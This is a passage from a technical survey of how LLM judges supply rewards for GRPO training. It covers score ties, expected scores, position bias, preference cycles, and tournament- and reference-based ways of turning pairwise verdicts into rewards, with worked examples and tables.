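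Repeat tests also miss errors that a judge makes every time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the same outputs ten times with one judge and then with three different judges. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 over the ten runs, depending on the criterion, and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. Some of the judges' disagreement may be only a difference in strictness, which cancels in GRPO, but the rest would affect the order of the answers.

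### Getting more from each score

A language model chooses its score by assigning a probability to each possible number, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. The expected score uses them all:

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

Suppose a judge assigns a 70% probability to a score of 8 for each of two answers. It assigns the remaining 30% as 25% on 9 and 5% on 7 for the first answer, and 5% on 9 and 25% on 7 for the second. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 8.2 and 7.8, which breaks the tie without another call to the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected score as the GRPO reward to separate rollouts more finely.

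Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the method on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known preferences, giving half credit for ties. Using the expected score instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. Where the most likely scores tied, the expected score was higher for the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Where they didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate, so using the expected score does little for pairs that the judge puts in the wrong order.

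This simple change can make pairwise comparison unnecessary when the judge is weak. Llama reached 79.3% with pointwise scoring, above its best pairwise result of 76.8%. GPT-4o still did better with pairwise comparison, at 90.5%.

Those scores came from judges that answered immediately. When the judges wrote an explanation first, their probabilities concentrated on fewer numbers. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the accuracy of Llama's expected scores dropped to 72.7%. Using expected scores therefore helps less when the judge reasons before scoring, and developers who use a commercial model may not have access to the probabilities.

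A finer scale seems like an even simpler remedy, but it works poorly without the expected score. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a scale of 1 to 9 with one of 1 to 99:

| Judge | Score used | Ties on 1–9 | Ties on 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Expected, rounded | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected, rounded | 26% | 7% |

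GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on the finer scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 13 scales and found a likely reason, which is that judges repeatedly choose certain numbers. On a scale of 0 to 5, the model gave the top score to 78.9% of 2,284 answers. In a further test with a range of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of them a 7.0. These were answers to different prompts, so the study does not measure ties within a group. But if two scores were independent, a top-score rate of 78.9% would make 62% of pairs tie at the maximum, and rollouts for the same prompt probably tie more often.

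### Splitting the score into rubric items

A rubric with separate items can produce many different totals even if each verdict is only yes or no. It separates rollouts that have different faults, but rollouts that meet the same items still tie, even if they differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. As the policy learns to meet every item, more of its rollouts tie at the maximum score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured such ties as the share of rollout pairs in a group that have identical rewards. In their example, six rollouts earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. GRPO gives an advantage of 0.47 to each rollout that earned 0.8, −0.28 to the one that earned 0.6 and −2.56 to the one that earned 0, so it still learns to avoid the failure but doesn't learn which of the six good answers is best.

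The researchers then replaced the true-or-false verdict on each item with a rating from 0 to 10. They tested two small policies and two judges on medical and scientific questions, for eight settings in total. Ratings reduced ties in all eight, and policies trained on ratings did better than those trained on verdicts in 10 of 16 test comparisons, though most of the gains were small. They did better in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the weaker one. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four of its settings, so some loss of accuracy on individual items can apparently be worthwhile if ratings separate more rollouts.

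### Changing the division

Developers can also keep the scores unchanged and skip dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The narrow group in the example would then have advantages of at most about 0.03, so its order would be just as wrong but would affect the policy update much less.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers an intermediate option, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It trains models to recommend lists of items, and one of its rewards is an average over up to 40 people's answers. If one list in a group matches a single person's answer and the others match nobody's, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that list the same advantage as if it had matched all 40 people's answers. With this reward, training a 3B model became unstable after about 850 steps. A 2B model, trained with an added control on list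 length, did better when dividing by the group's standard deviation than by the batch's. Magnifying small differences is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of learning from groups that have them.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Another repair discards the size of the gaps and keeps the order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models trained on preferences are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is. Their method sorts a group by score and assigns evenly spaced advantages from 2 to −2:

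$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's rank, with 1 for the best. One extreme score can no longer dominate the group, and small but correct differences count as much as large ones.

Choi and colleagues compared this rank-based method with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, using the same trained reward models and groups of eight rollouts. At equal training steps, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained 8B model's responses in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat prompts. The rank-based method also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. However, its advantage values are larger, with a mean square of 1.71 for eight rollouts against 1 for GRPO. They link the faster convergence to the larger updates, so the speed is weak evidence that ranks are a better signal.

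Replacing the scores with ranks can't correct their order. In the worked example, A comes fifth and H fourth. If the ranks are standardised as GRPO standardises scores, A's advantage goes from −0.09 to −0.22 and H's from 0.07 to 0.22, so both mistakes get larger.

Rankings that come directly from a comparing judge also lose the gaps. Zhang and colleagues convert their tournament's ranks into evenly spaced rewards and then standardise them. In a strict ranking, the best rollout's advantage is always

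$$\sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}}$$

which is about 1.53 when G = 8, whether the answers differ greatly or hardly at all. Suppose one rollout deserves a 9 and the other seven deserve a 4. Accurate scores would give the best rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A strict ranking gives the best one 1.53 and spreads the seven equal failures from 1.09 to −1.53, so training encourages three of them for no reason. Only with G = 2 do untied scores and ranks always give the same advantages.

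GRPO rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread, so a wider range of scores is no benefit in itself. This weakens the argument by Wang, Li and colleagues that win rates, the share of comparisons each image wins, help because they spread out more than clustered scores do. Comparing answers helps in a group with a narrow score range only if the judge then orders near-equal answers more accurately, and in Yu's landing test every format was close to chance when the true rewards were nearly equal.

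Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem for strict rankings either, because their rewards have the same spread in every group. The judge has to be able to rate answers as equally good. Jia and colleagues let the judge put several rollouts in the same tier. If all the correct rollouts share one tier, their ranking rewards are all zero.

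## Order effects and preference cycles

Comparing answers in pairs avoids many of the ties that scoring them individually produces, but a verdict can depend on which answer the judge reads first, and verdicts on different pairs can contradict one another.

### Measuring position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, researchers have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks the answer in the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs for which this happens.

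In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice of winner for 54.7% of the pairs, more than the 50% expected from random choice. Its accuracy was almost the same in both orders (51.3% and 51.5%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

A judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on that pair averages 50%. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, accuracy was about 53% for Qwen3.5-9B and about 71% for both Qwen3-VL-8B and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's overall lead over Qwen3-VL-8B (65.8% against 62.0%) therefore came from changing its verdict less often.

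Two other studies report rates for text. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used two datasets of long outputs.

| Source | Judge | Answers compared | Winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | Misleading pairs | 14.7% |
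| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Misleading pairs | 32.0% |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Edited images | 25.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Edited images | 44.1% |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Edited images | 54.7% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-5.2 | Long outputs, first dataset | 55.6% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-4o-mini | Long outputs, second dataset | 78.7% |

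More accurate judges tend to be more consistent on the same material. Across the eight judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, accuracy and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.96. But GPT-5.2's result shows that a capable judge can still be very sensitive to order on some tasks.

The inconsistency rate reflects both position bias and random variation. Comparing how often a judge chooses each position in both orders helps to separate them, because a judge that varied at random would choose the first position both times about as often as the second. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, with 68 pairs against 38.

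Another common measure is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports gaps of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Verdicts can be unstable even when the gap is near zero, because a judge may favor the first position on some pairs and the second on others, and these preferences can cancel out.

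The direction of a judge's order bias can depend on which model wrote the answers. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had GPT-5-mini compare solutions to competition maths problems. It chose the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written them and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. If a developer measures the bias once and subtracts a fixed correction, that correction could therefore make the bias worse after training changes the policy's answers.

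*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared judges with teachers who had chosen which of two texts students would find easier. Most order effects occurred in pairs that were close in the teachers' ranking, though every judge also changed some verdicts on pairs that were far apart. Rollouts from one policy are often close in quality, so benchmark rates may understate how often order effects occur in training.

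### What each remedy does

Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B. The judge picks A 84% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, the usual remedies give these results:

| Procedure | Calls | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| A always second | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
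| Random order | 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Both orders, coin toss if they disagree | 2 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

Randomizing the order of the answers gives neither an advantage on average, but it turns the bias into noise, because an answer may still win or lose a single comparison due to its position. Some of this noise cancels over the many comparisons in a group.

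Averaging the verdicts from both orders produces a tie when they disagree. A's average result stays at 0.67 of a win, but the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.10, with twice as many judge calls. Two calls that each used a random order would reduce the variance to 0.11, so most of the benefit here comes from making a second call, and only a little from balancing the order. Balancing matters more when the order bias is stronger.

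These figures assume independent errors, but Yang, Hou and Yang found that repeated votes from one judge had highly correlated errors. Taking the majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Swapping the answers between calls at least gives the judge a different prompt.

The third remedy is to keep a verdict only when both orders agree. Its effect depends on how the developer treats disagreements. If each disagreement counts as a tie, worth half a win, the rewards are the same as with averaging unless the judge returns graded verdicts. If the judge strongly prefers A in one order and barely prefers B in the other, averaging still favours A, while the agreement rule ignores the difference in strength.

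Guan and Du settle disagreements at random because each match in their tournament needs a winner. If the judge must always choose, this is no better than a single call in random order, because A wins with probability $(p_1 + p_2)/2$ either way, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are A's chances of winning in the two orders. Dropping the disagreements makes the remaining verdicts more accurate (84% in the example) but loses half the comparisons and leaves rollouts with different numbers of opponents.

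None of these procedures recovers a preference that the bias has hidden. If position decides every verdict, randomizing the order produces random verdicts, and averaging over both orders produces only ties. Ties are safer because they leave the policy unchanged. Developers can also try to reduce the bias in the judge itself. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes judges that are rewarded during training for giving the same verdict in both orders.

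### How a cycle removes the signal

Even a judge with no position bias can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each answer then wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 0.5. As with tied scores, the policy learns nothing from the group.

In a larger group, the cycle removes only part of the training signal. If a fourth response, D, loses to A, B and C, each of those three wins two of its three comparisons. Their advantages are 0.58 each and D's is −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid D but not which of the others to prefer.

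Researchers count cycles in different ways. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports the share of all triples that form a cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of groups that contain at least one cycle, a share that grows with group size. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples but in 62.5% of groups of four.

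Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5.0% of four-answer groups from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of triples of long-form answers for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A group of 16 rollouts contains 560 triples, so even a rate of 1% per triple would mean five or six cycles in a typical group. The rate may be higher among rollouts than among benchmark answers, since earlier work cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found more contradictions between items of similar quality.

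A judge can have a low cycle rate just because it declares many ties. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four instructions and found cycle rates from 2.3% to 6.7%. The instruction with the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, at 76.8%, while the one with the most cycles had an accuracy of 85.7%. They explain that cautious instructions produce more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

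### Contradictions that involve ties

*TrustJudge* (2025) defines a wider class of contradictions, which includes rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring C to A. This pattern need not be a mistake. If the true qualities of A, B and C are 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the judge detects only differences above 0.5, it will rate A equal to B and B equal to C but correctly prefer C to A.

Such a contradiction does little harm to the reward. If a tie counts as half a win, C has a win rate of 0.75, B has 0.5 and A has 0.25, which is the right order. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that most contradictions were of this kind for every judge. The total also correlated strongly with order inconsistency (0.93), which suggests that both mostly reflect indecision about close pairs. A high rate of "non-transitivity" can therefore overstate how often the comparisons fail to give a useful signal.

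### Cycles without mistakes

A judge that weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without making any errors. Suppose it gives three short stories these marks:

| Story | Plot | Style | Originality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Y | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |

If the judge prefers whichever story is better on more criteria, X beats Y on plot and originality, Y beats Z on plot and style, and Z beats X on style and originality. Repeating the comparisons will give the same cycle. Z has the highest total because the totals also include the size of each difference, which a count of criteria leaves out. The order of the totals depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

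*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles in data that involved no judge. It compared language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, using three measures at a time as votes on which model was better. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. The search covered many combinations of models and measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but gives little indication of how often a given triple forms one.

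If cycles are real preferences, a reward model could learn them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$s(i, j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The strength of the preference for answer $i$ over answer $j$, written $s(i,j)$, has two terms. The first uses the scores $r$ to rank the answers. The second can represent a cycle. It describes each answer with a list of numbers $v$, and the matrix $W$ combines two such lists so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. The model improved on its baselines on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% in the example Huang and colleagues highlight. This small gain suggests that a single score per answer already captures most of the preferences in that test.

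### Training on the weakest criterion

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, attribute preference cycles to inconsistent verdicts on a single criterion and to the merging of several criteria into one verdict. To avoid merging criteria, they first had Qwen3-14B compare answers on one checklist item at a time. On 100 prompts, this produced fewer cycles than asking for one verdict on the whole checklist, but some remained.

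In a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer, so there is no best answer to aim for. One alternative from game theory is to look for a policy that does best against its toughest opponent. If the judge gives one overall verdict on the stories, a policy that writes X, Y and Z equally often wins half its comparisons against any of them, counting a match between identical stories as half a win.

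With separate criteria this guarantee fails. An opponent that always writes X wins most comparisons on plot, and the mixed policy's win rate on that criterion is only 17%. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the opponent. For each prompt, their goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \Big[P_k(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') + \beta\, D(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $k$ is a criterion, $\pi'$ is the opponent, and $D$ measures how far the opponent has moved from a reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the opponent closer to that model.

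The opponent needs no training, because a formula gives its best strategy. The method, PROSPER, samples answers from the policy and from the reference model and compares them on every checklist item. It finds the item on which the policy does worst and gives more weight to the reference answers that the policy has most trouble beating. An answer then earns credit for beating those reference answers on that item.

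Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model with PROSPER, with two simplified versions, and with RLCF, an earlier method that scores each answer on each checklist item and adds up the weighted scores. GPT-5-mini judged the results on two benchmarks for chat and instruction following:

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 |
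| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with a fixed opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

Separate criteria added five points on Arena-Hard and nothing on AlpacaEval. With a 3B model, they added 3.1 points on Arena-Hard and 13.5 on AlpacaEval. But the evidence that handling cycles caused these gains is indirect. Focusing on the policy's weakest criterion could help even if the judge never produced a cycle, and RLCF differs from PROSPER both in using pointwise scores and in how it combines them.

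### Deleting the contradictory verdicts

*Voting with the Graph* treats most cycles as random errors. Its method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, then looks for the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. D's win over A is the only single result whose removal breaks every cycle.

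| Answer | Win rate | Advantage | Wins minus losses after repair | Advantage after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.26 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.33 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | 0.33 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.26 |

The repair restores the full order, which the win rates did not preserve. Liu and colleagues use a fast approximation that doesn't always find the smallest set. In this example A and B start tied, so the result can depend on which one the approximation places first.

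The method works less well on a plain three-answer cycle. The three preferences are symmetrical, so there is no way to tell which one is wrong, and removing any one of them gives advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The policy is then trained on an arbitrary order, whereas using win rates as rewards would have left it unchanged because all three answers tie. The method also can't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, because such a bias produces no cycles.

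Liu and colleagues tested the repair by training Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Over five runs, the average Arena-Hard score was 52.9 with the repair and 51.6 with plain win rates. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 in each case, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Breaking cycles at random scored 51.6, the same as leaving them in. With an 8B model and a different optimiser, the repair led by 0.6 points.

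In a group without cycles, the repaired rewards give the same advantages as win rates, so any benefit must come from groups with cycles. In simulations with independent errors, 85% of the verdicts the method removed were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. This supports the method if cycles arise by accident, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may delete valid preferences when the cycles are genuine, as in the example of the three stories.

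### What scoring avoids

A pointwise judge that scores each answer once can't produce cycles or contradictions with ties. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The judge also sees each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect their scores. A listwise judge that returns one ranking also avoids cycles, but the order in which it reads the answers can still affect the ranking.

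Even very noisy pointwise scores produce a ranking without contradictions, so their errors are harder to notice. A pairwise judge with the same weakness would produce cycles and reversals that a developer could count.

A judge's pointwise scores for two answers can also conflict with its pairwise comparison of them, which *TrustJudge* counts as an inconsistency. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B gave both images the same score in 56.6% of the pairs in one test. A judge that has to pick a winner contradicts its own scores on every such pair.

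Scoring with a rubric also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour the first item in the rubric and others the last. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, replacing a fixed order with a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

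## Ways to turn comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs one number per rollout, but a pairwise judge returns verdicts on pairs. A developer therefore has to decide which pairs to compare and how to combine the results. These choices can greatly change the reward even when the verdicts stay the same.

Suppose a policy samples eight rollouts, A to H, with A the best and H the worst. The judge prefers the better rollout in every pair, except that it prefers E to A.

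### Every pair

The most direct reward is the win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} o_{ij}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 if rollout $i$ beats rollout $j$, 0 if it loses and usually ½ if they tie. A and B each win six of their seven comparisons, C wins five, D and E each win four, and F, G and H win two, one and none. The judge's mistake moves one win from A to E, leaving A level with B and E level with D. The other six win rates don't change.

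Each comparison awards one point in total, so the average win rate in a group is always one-half, however good the rollouts are. GRPO ignores the group's average, but a developer can't use this reward to monitor training. Gao and colleagues show that, with rewards of this kind, GRPO trains the model to produce rollouts that beat the others in their group.

The reward depends on how ties are scored. In the all-pairs version of *ArenaRL*, the trip-planning method, Zhang and colleagues give a rollout a point only when it scores strictly higher than the rollout it is compared with. A rollout that ties every comparison therefore gets zero, the same as one that loses every comparison.

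*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy as its own judge. The policy compares each pair of rollouts several times, with the order swapped in half the comparisons. A rollout's reward is its number of wins divided by the number of comparisons in the whole group. This is called a Copeland-style reward in the paper, after a voting method that ranks candidates by their head-to-head results. With four rollouts, each takes part in half of the comparisons, so its reward is half its win rate. This factor is the same for every rollout and cancels in GRPO.

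SERL also adjusts the reward for length. A win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than 20%, and a counted win is worth the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winner that is 10% longer than the loser earns 0.91 of a win, and one that is 10% shorter earns 1.11. The total is still divided by the number of comparisons, including those that don't count. So an answer much longer or shorter than all the others gets zero, even if the judge preferred it every time.

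The judge also receives a reward of +1 for each verdict that agrees with the order of the win rates and −1 for each verdict that contradicts it. This trains the judge to be consistent, which helps only if that order is mostly right.

### What repeated verdicts add

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that a good reward should preserve the order of the answers and reflect how far apart they are. They count each answer's wins within its group and hold that this does both. But the difference in wins between two answers depends on how many others fall between them in quality. An answer leads the next-best one by one win whether that one is nearly as good or far worse.

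Repeating a comparison can give some indication of how far apart two answers are in quality, because a noisy judge's verdicts vary more when the answers are close. Suppose the judge compares answers A and E eight times and E wins five. SERL counts every verdict, so E gets 0.625 of a win and A gets 0.375. RRC takes a majority vote, so E gets the whole win, just as it would after winning 8–0. Majority voting makes the order more reliable but discards the information about how close the result was.

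RRC uses the vote counts to resolve preference cycles, accepting the clearest verdicts first. In the example, if A beats B 7–1, B beats E 7–1 and E beats A 5–3, RRC accepts the two 7–1 results first. These imply that A is better than E, so RRC overrules the 5–3 result and recovers the true order. The repair method in *Voting with the Graph* has no vote counts to use.

### One opponent for the whole group

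A cheaper approach compares every rollout with the same opponent. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, pick that opponent at random from the group. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), uses the result directly as the advantage:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ scores higher than the opponent} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

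BRPO doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation. A tie counts as a loss and gets −1, and so does a split result if the judge votes more than once. The opponent also gets −1, since it can't score higher than itself.

If the opponent is D, then A, B and C get +1 and the other five get −1. If it is E, then B, C and D get +1, but A gets −1 because of the judge's one mistake. The same mistake only lowered A's win rate from 1 to 6/7.

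Averaged over all seven opponents, a rollout's advantage would be $2w_i - 1$, which is its win rate $w_i$ rescaled to run from −1 to 1. BRPO therefore estimates the win rate from a single comparison. On any one step it records only whether a rollout is above or below the opponent, so A scores no higher than C when the opponent is D.

The choice of opponent affects the whole group at once. A very strong opponent gives nearly every rollout −1 and a very weak one gives nearly every rollout +1, so BRPO discards a group if

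$$\frac{\left|\sum_i A_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

In the example, this happens if the opponent is A, B or H, because seven of the eight advantages then have the same sign. BRPO would discard the group in three of eight draws even though the judge had separated the rollouts almost perfectly.

Another single-opponent method, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues use as a baseline, compares each rollout with one answer that the policy produces by greedy decoding (choosing the most likely token at each step). The reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict that the rollout is better. In principle, a clear win then gets a higher reward than a narrow one. But when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probabilities tend to collapse towards 0 or 1, and the reward becomes nearly as coarse as BRPO's. The probability also measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from how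 much better the rollout is.

### References that stay fixed

The opponents can also come from outside the group. *Tournament Style RL* (2026) describes collecting a small set of answers of varying quality before training and ranking them. Each rollout then meets every one of these reference answers, and its reward is the share it beats. RRC has a similar version, which generates the references with a fixed earlier model. With $n$ references $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the reward is

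$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{rollout } i \text{ beats } a_k]$$

Suppose there are four references. The worst is below H in quality, the second lies between F and G, the third lies between C and D, and the best is above A. If the judge makes no mistakes in these comparisons, A, B and C get a reward of 0.75, D, E and F get 0.5, and G and H get 0.25. The judge's mistake about A and E has no effect because the judge never compares the two. But A and C get the same reward, even though A is better. With $n$ references there are only $n + 1$ possible rewards, so how well the rewards separate the rollouts depends on where the references fall in quality.

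The reward also does not depend on which references a rollout beat. A rollout that beats only the best reference gets the same reward as one that beats only the worst, although the first result is much more likely to be a mistake by the judge.

Scoring rollouts against fixed references lets a developer compare rewards over time. If the policy improves, its average reward goes up, whereas the average win rate within a group stays at one-half. Each rollout's reward also doesn't depend on the other rollouts, as with pointwise scoring.

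Researchers disagree about whether references should change as the policy improves. Jia, Yang and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier group but decided against it because the policy soon surpasses such an answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prefer a fixed source because it keeps the standard constant while the policy changes. A fixed standard is stable, but with four references, for example, all the rewards tie once every rollout beats the same three and loses to the fourth. References that cover a wide range of quality delay this problem but don't remove it.

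### Knockout tournaments

A tournament ranks rollouts without comparing every pair. In a single-elimination bracket of eight rollouts, the judge compares them in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two. A rollout's rank depends on how many rounds it wins.

The weakness of this design is that a match removes the loser however good it is. Even with a perfect judge, a random draw makes the best two rollouts meet in the first round with probability 1/7 and in the second round with probability 2/7. The second-best rollout therefore misses the final in three of seven draws. If it goes out in the first round, it can finish no higher than fifth. Zhang and colleagues turn ranks into rewards with

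$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

where the best rollout has rank 0. Fifth place out of eight gives an advantage of −0.22 after GRPO's standardisation, so training would discourage the second-best answer in the group.

*ArenaRL* reduces this risk by seeding the bracket. One of the eight rollouts comes from greedy decoding, and the judge first compares each of the other seven with it. The judge scores both rollouts in each comparison, and the method averages the greedy rollout's seven scores. It then seeds the rollouts by score. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on, so strong rollouts shouldn't meet early. The method ranks rollouts eliminated in the same round by their average scores.

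Zhang and colleagues also tested ranking rollouts by their seeding scores alone. This avoids the second set of matches, but the scores mainly reflect how each rollout compares with the greedy one. The judge never compares two sampled rollouts directly, so it can easily miss small differences between them.

If the seeding puts the eight rollouts in the right order, A meets H, D and B but never E, so the bracket returns the true order despite the judge's mistake. But if the seeding puts E last, A meets E in the first round, loses, and finishes fifth at best. Seeding makes this less likely, but a single wrong verdict can still give the best rollout a low rank.

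Zhang and colleagues also tried two other formats. In double elimination, a rollout is eliminated after two losses. They drew these brackets at random to keep the number of comparisons close to that of the seeded version. In a Swiss tournament, no rollout is eliminated, and each round pairs rollouts with the same record. Total wins decide the ranking, and the number of wins by a rollout's past opponents breaks ties. After training on trip planning, the seeded bracket had an average win rate of 32.5%, the closest to the 32.9% from comparing every pair. Double elimination reached 30.2% and the Swiss format 28.3%, so good seeding apparently helped more than letting rollouts lose once without being eliminated.

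### Repeating the tournament

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, deal with unlucky draws by running several tournaments. Their method works as follows:

1. Shuffle the rollouts and split them into small heats of two or four.
2. Ask the judge to pick one winner from each heat of two, or two winners from each heat of four, and give each winner a point.
3. Repeat with the winners until only one rollout remains, or two with the larger heats.
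4. Run the whole tournament $M$ times with new draws and add up the points.

The total $s_i$ then becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

GRPO would cancel this scaling if comparisons were the only source of reward, but the method also adds 1 for correct formatting, so the scaling affects how much the comparisons count relative to formatting. A correctly formatted rollout with the fewest points gets a total reward of 1, the same as a badly formatted rollout with the most points.

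In one tournament with heats of two, the champion gets three points, the runner-up gets two, the other two semi-finalists get one each, and the remaining four rollouts get none. A single tournament therefore can't separate the bottom half of the group, but repeated tournaments can, because different draws give different rollouts a chance to win.

Over all possible draws in the example, A averages 2.26 points, B 1.73, C 1.07, E 0.80, D 0.71, F 0.29, G 0.14 and H 0. E finishes ahead of D because E can beat A. If the judge made no mistakes, A would average 3 points and B 1.43, since B can't win a tournament that includes A. Their win rates would differ by only 1/7. So repeated knockouts give most of the reward to the top of the group, even when the best rollout is only slightly better than the next.

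The table shows the advantages that each method would give the eight rollouts. The repeated-knockout column assumes enough repeats to average out the effect of the random draw, and the seeded-bracket column assumes correct seeding.

| Rollout | Every pair | BRPO, opponent D | BRPO, opponent E | Four fixed references | Seeded bracket | Repeated knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.18 | 1 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
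| B | 1.18 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| C | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.24 | −1 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
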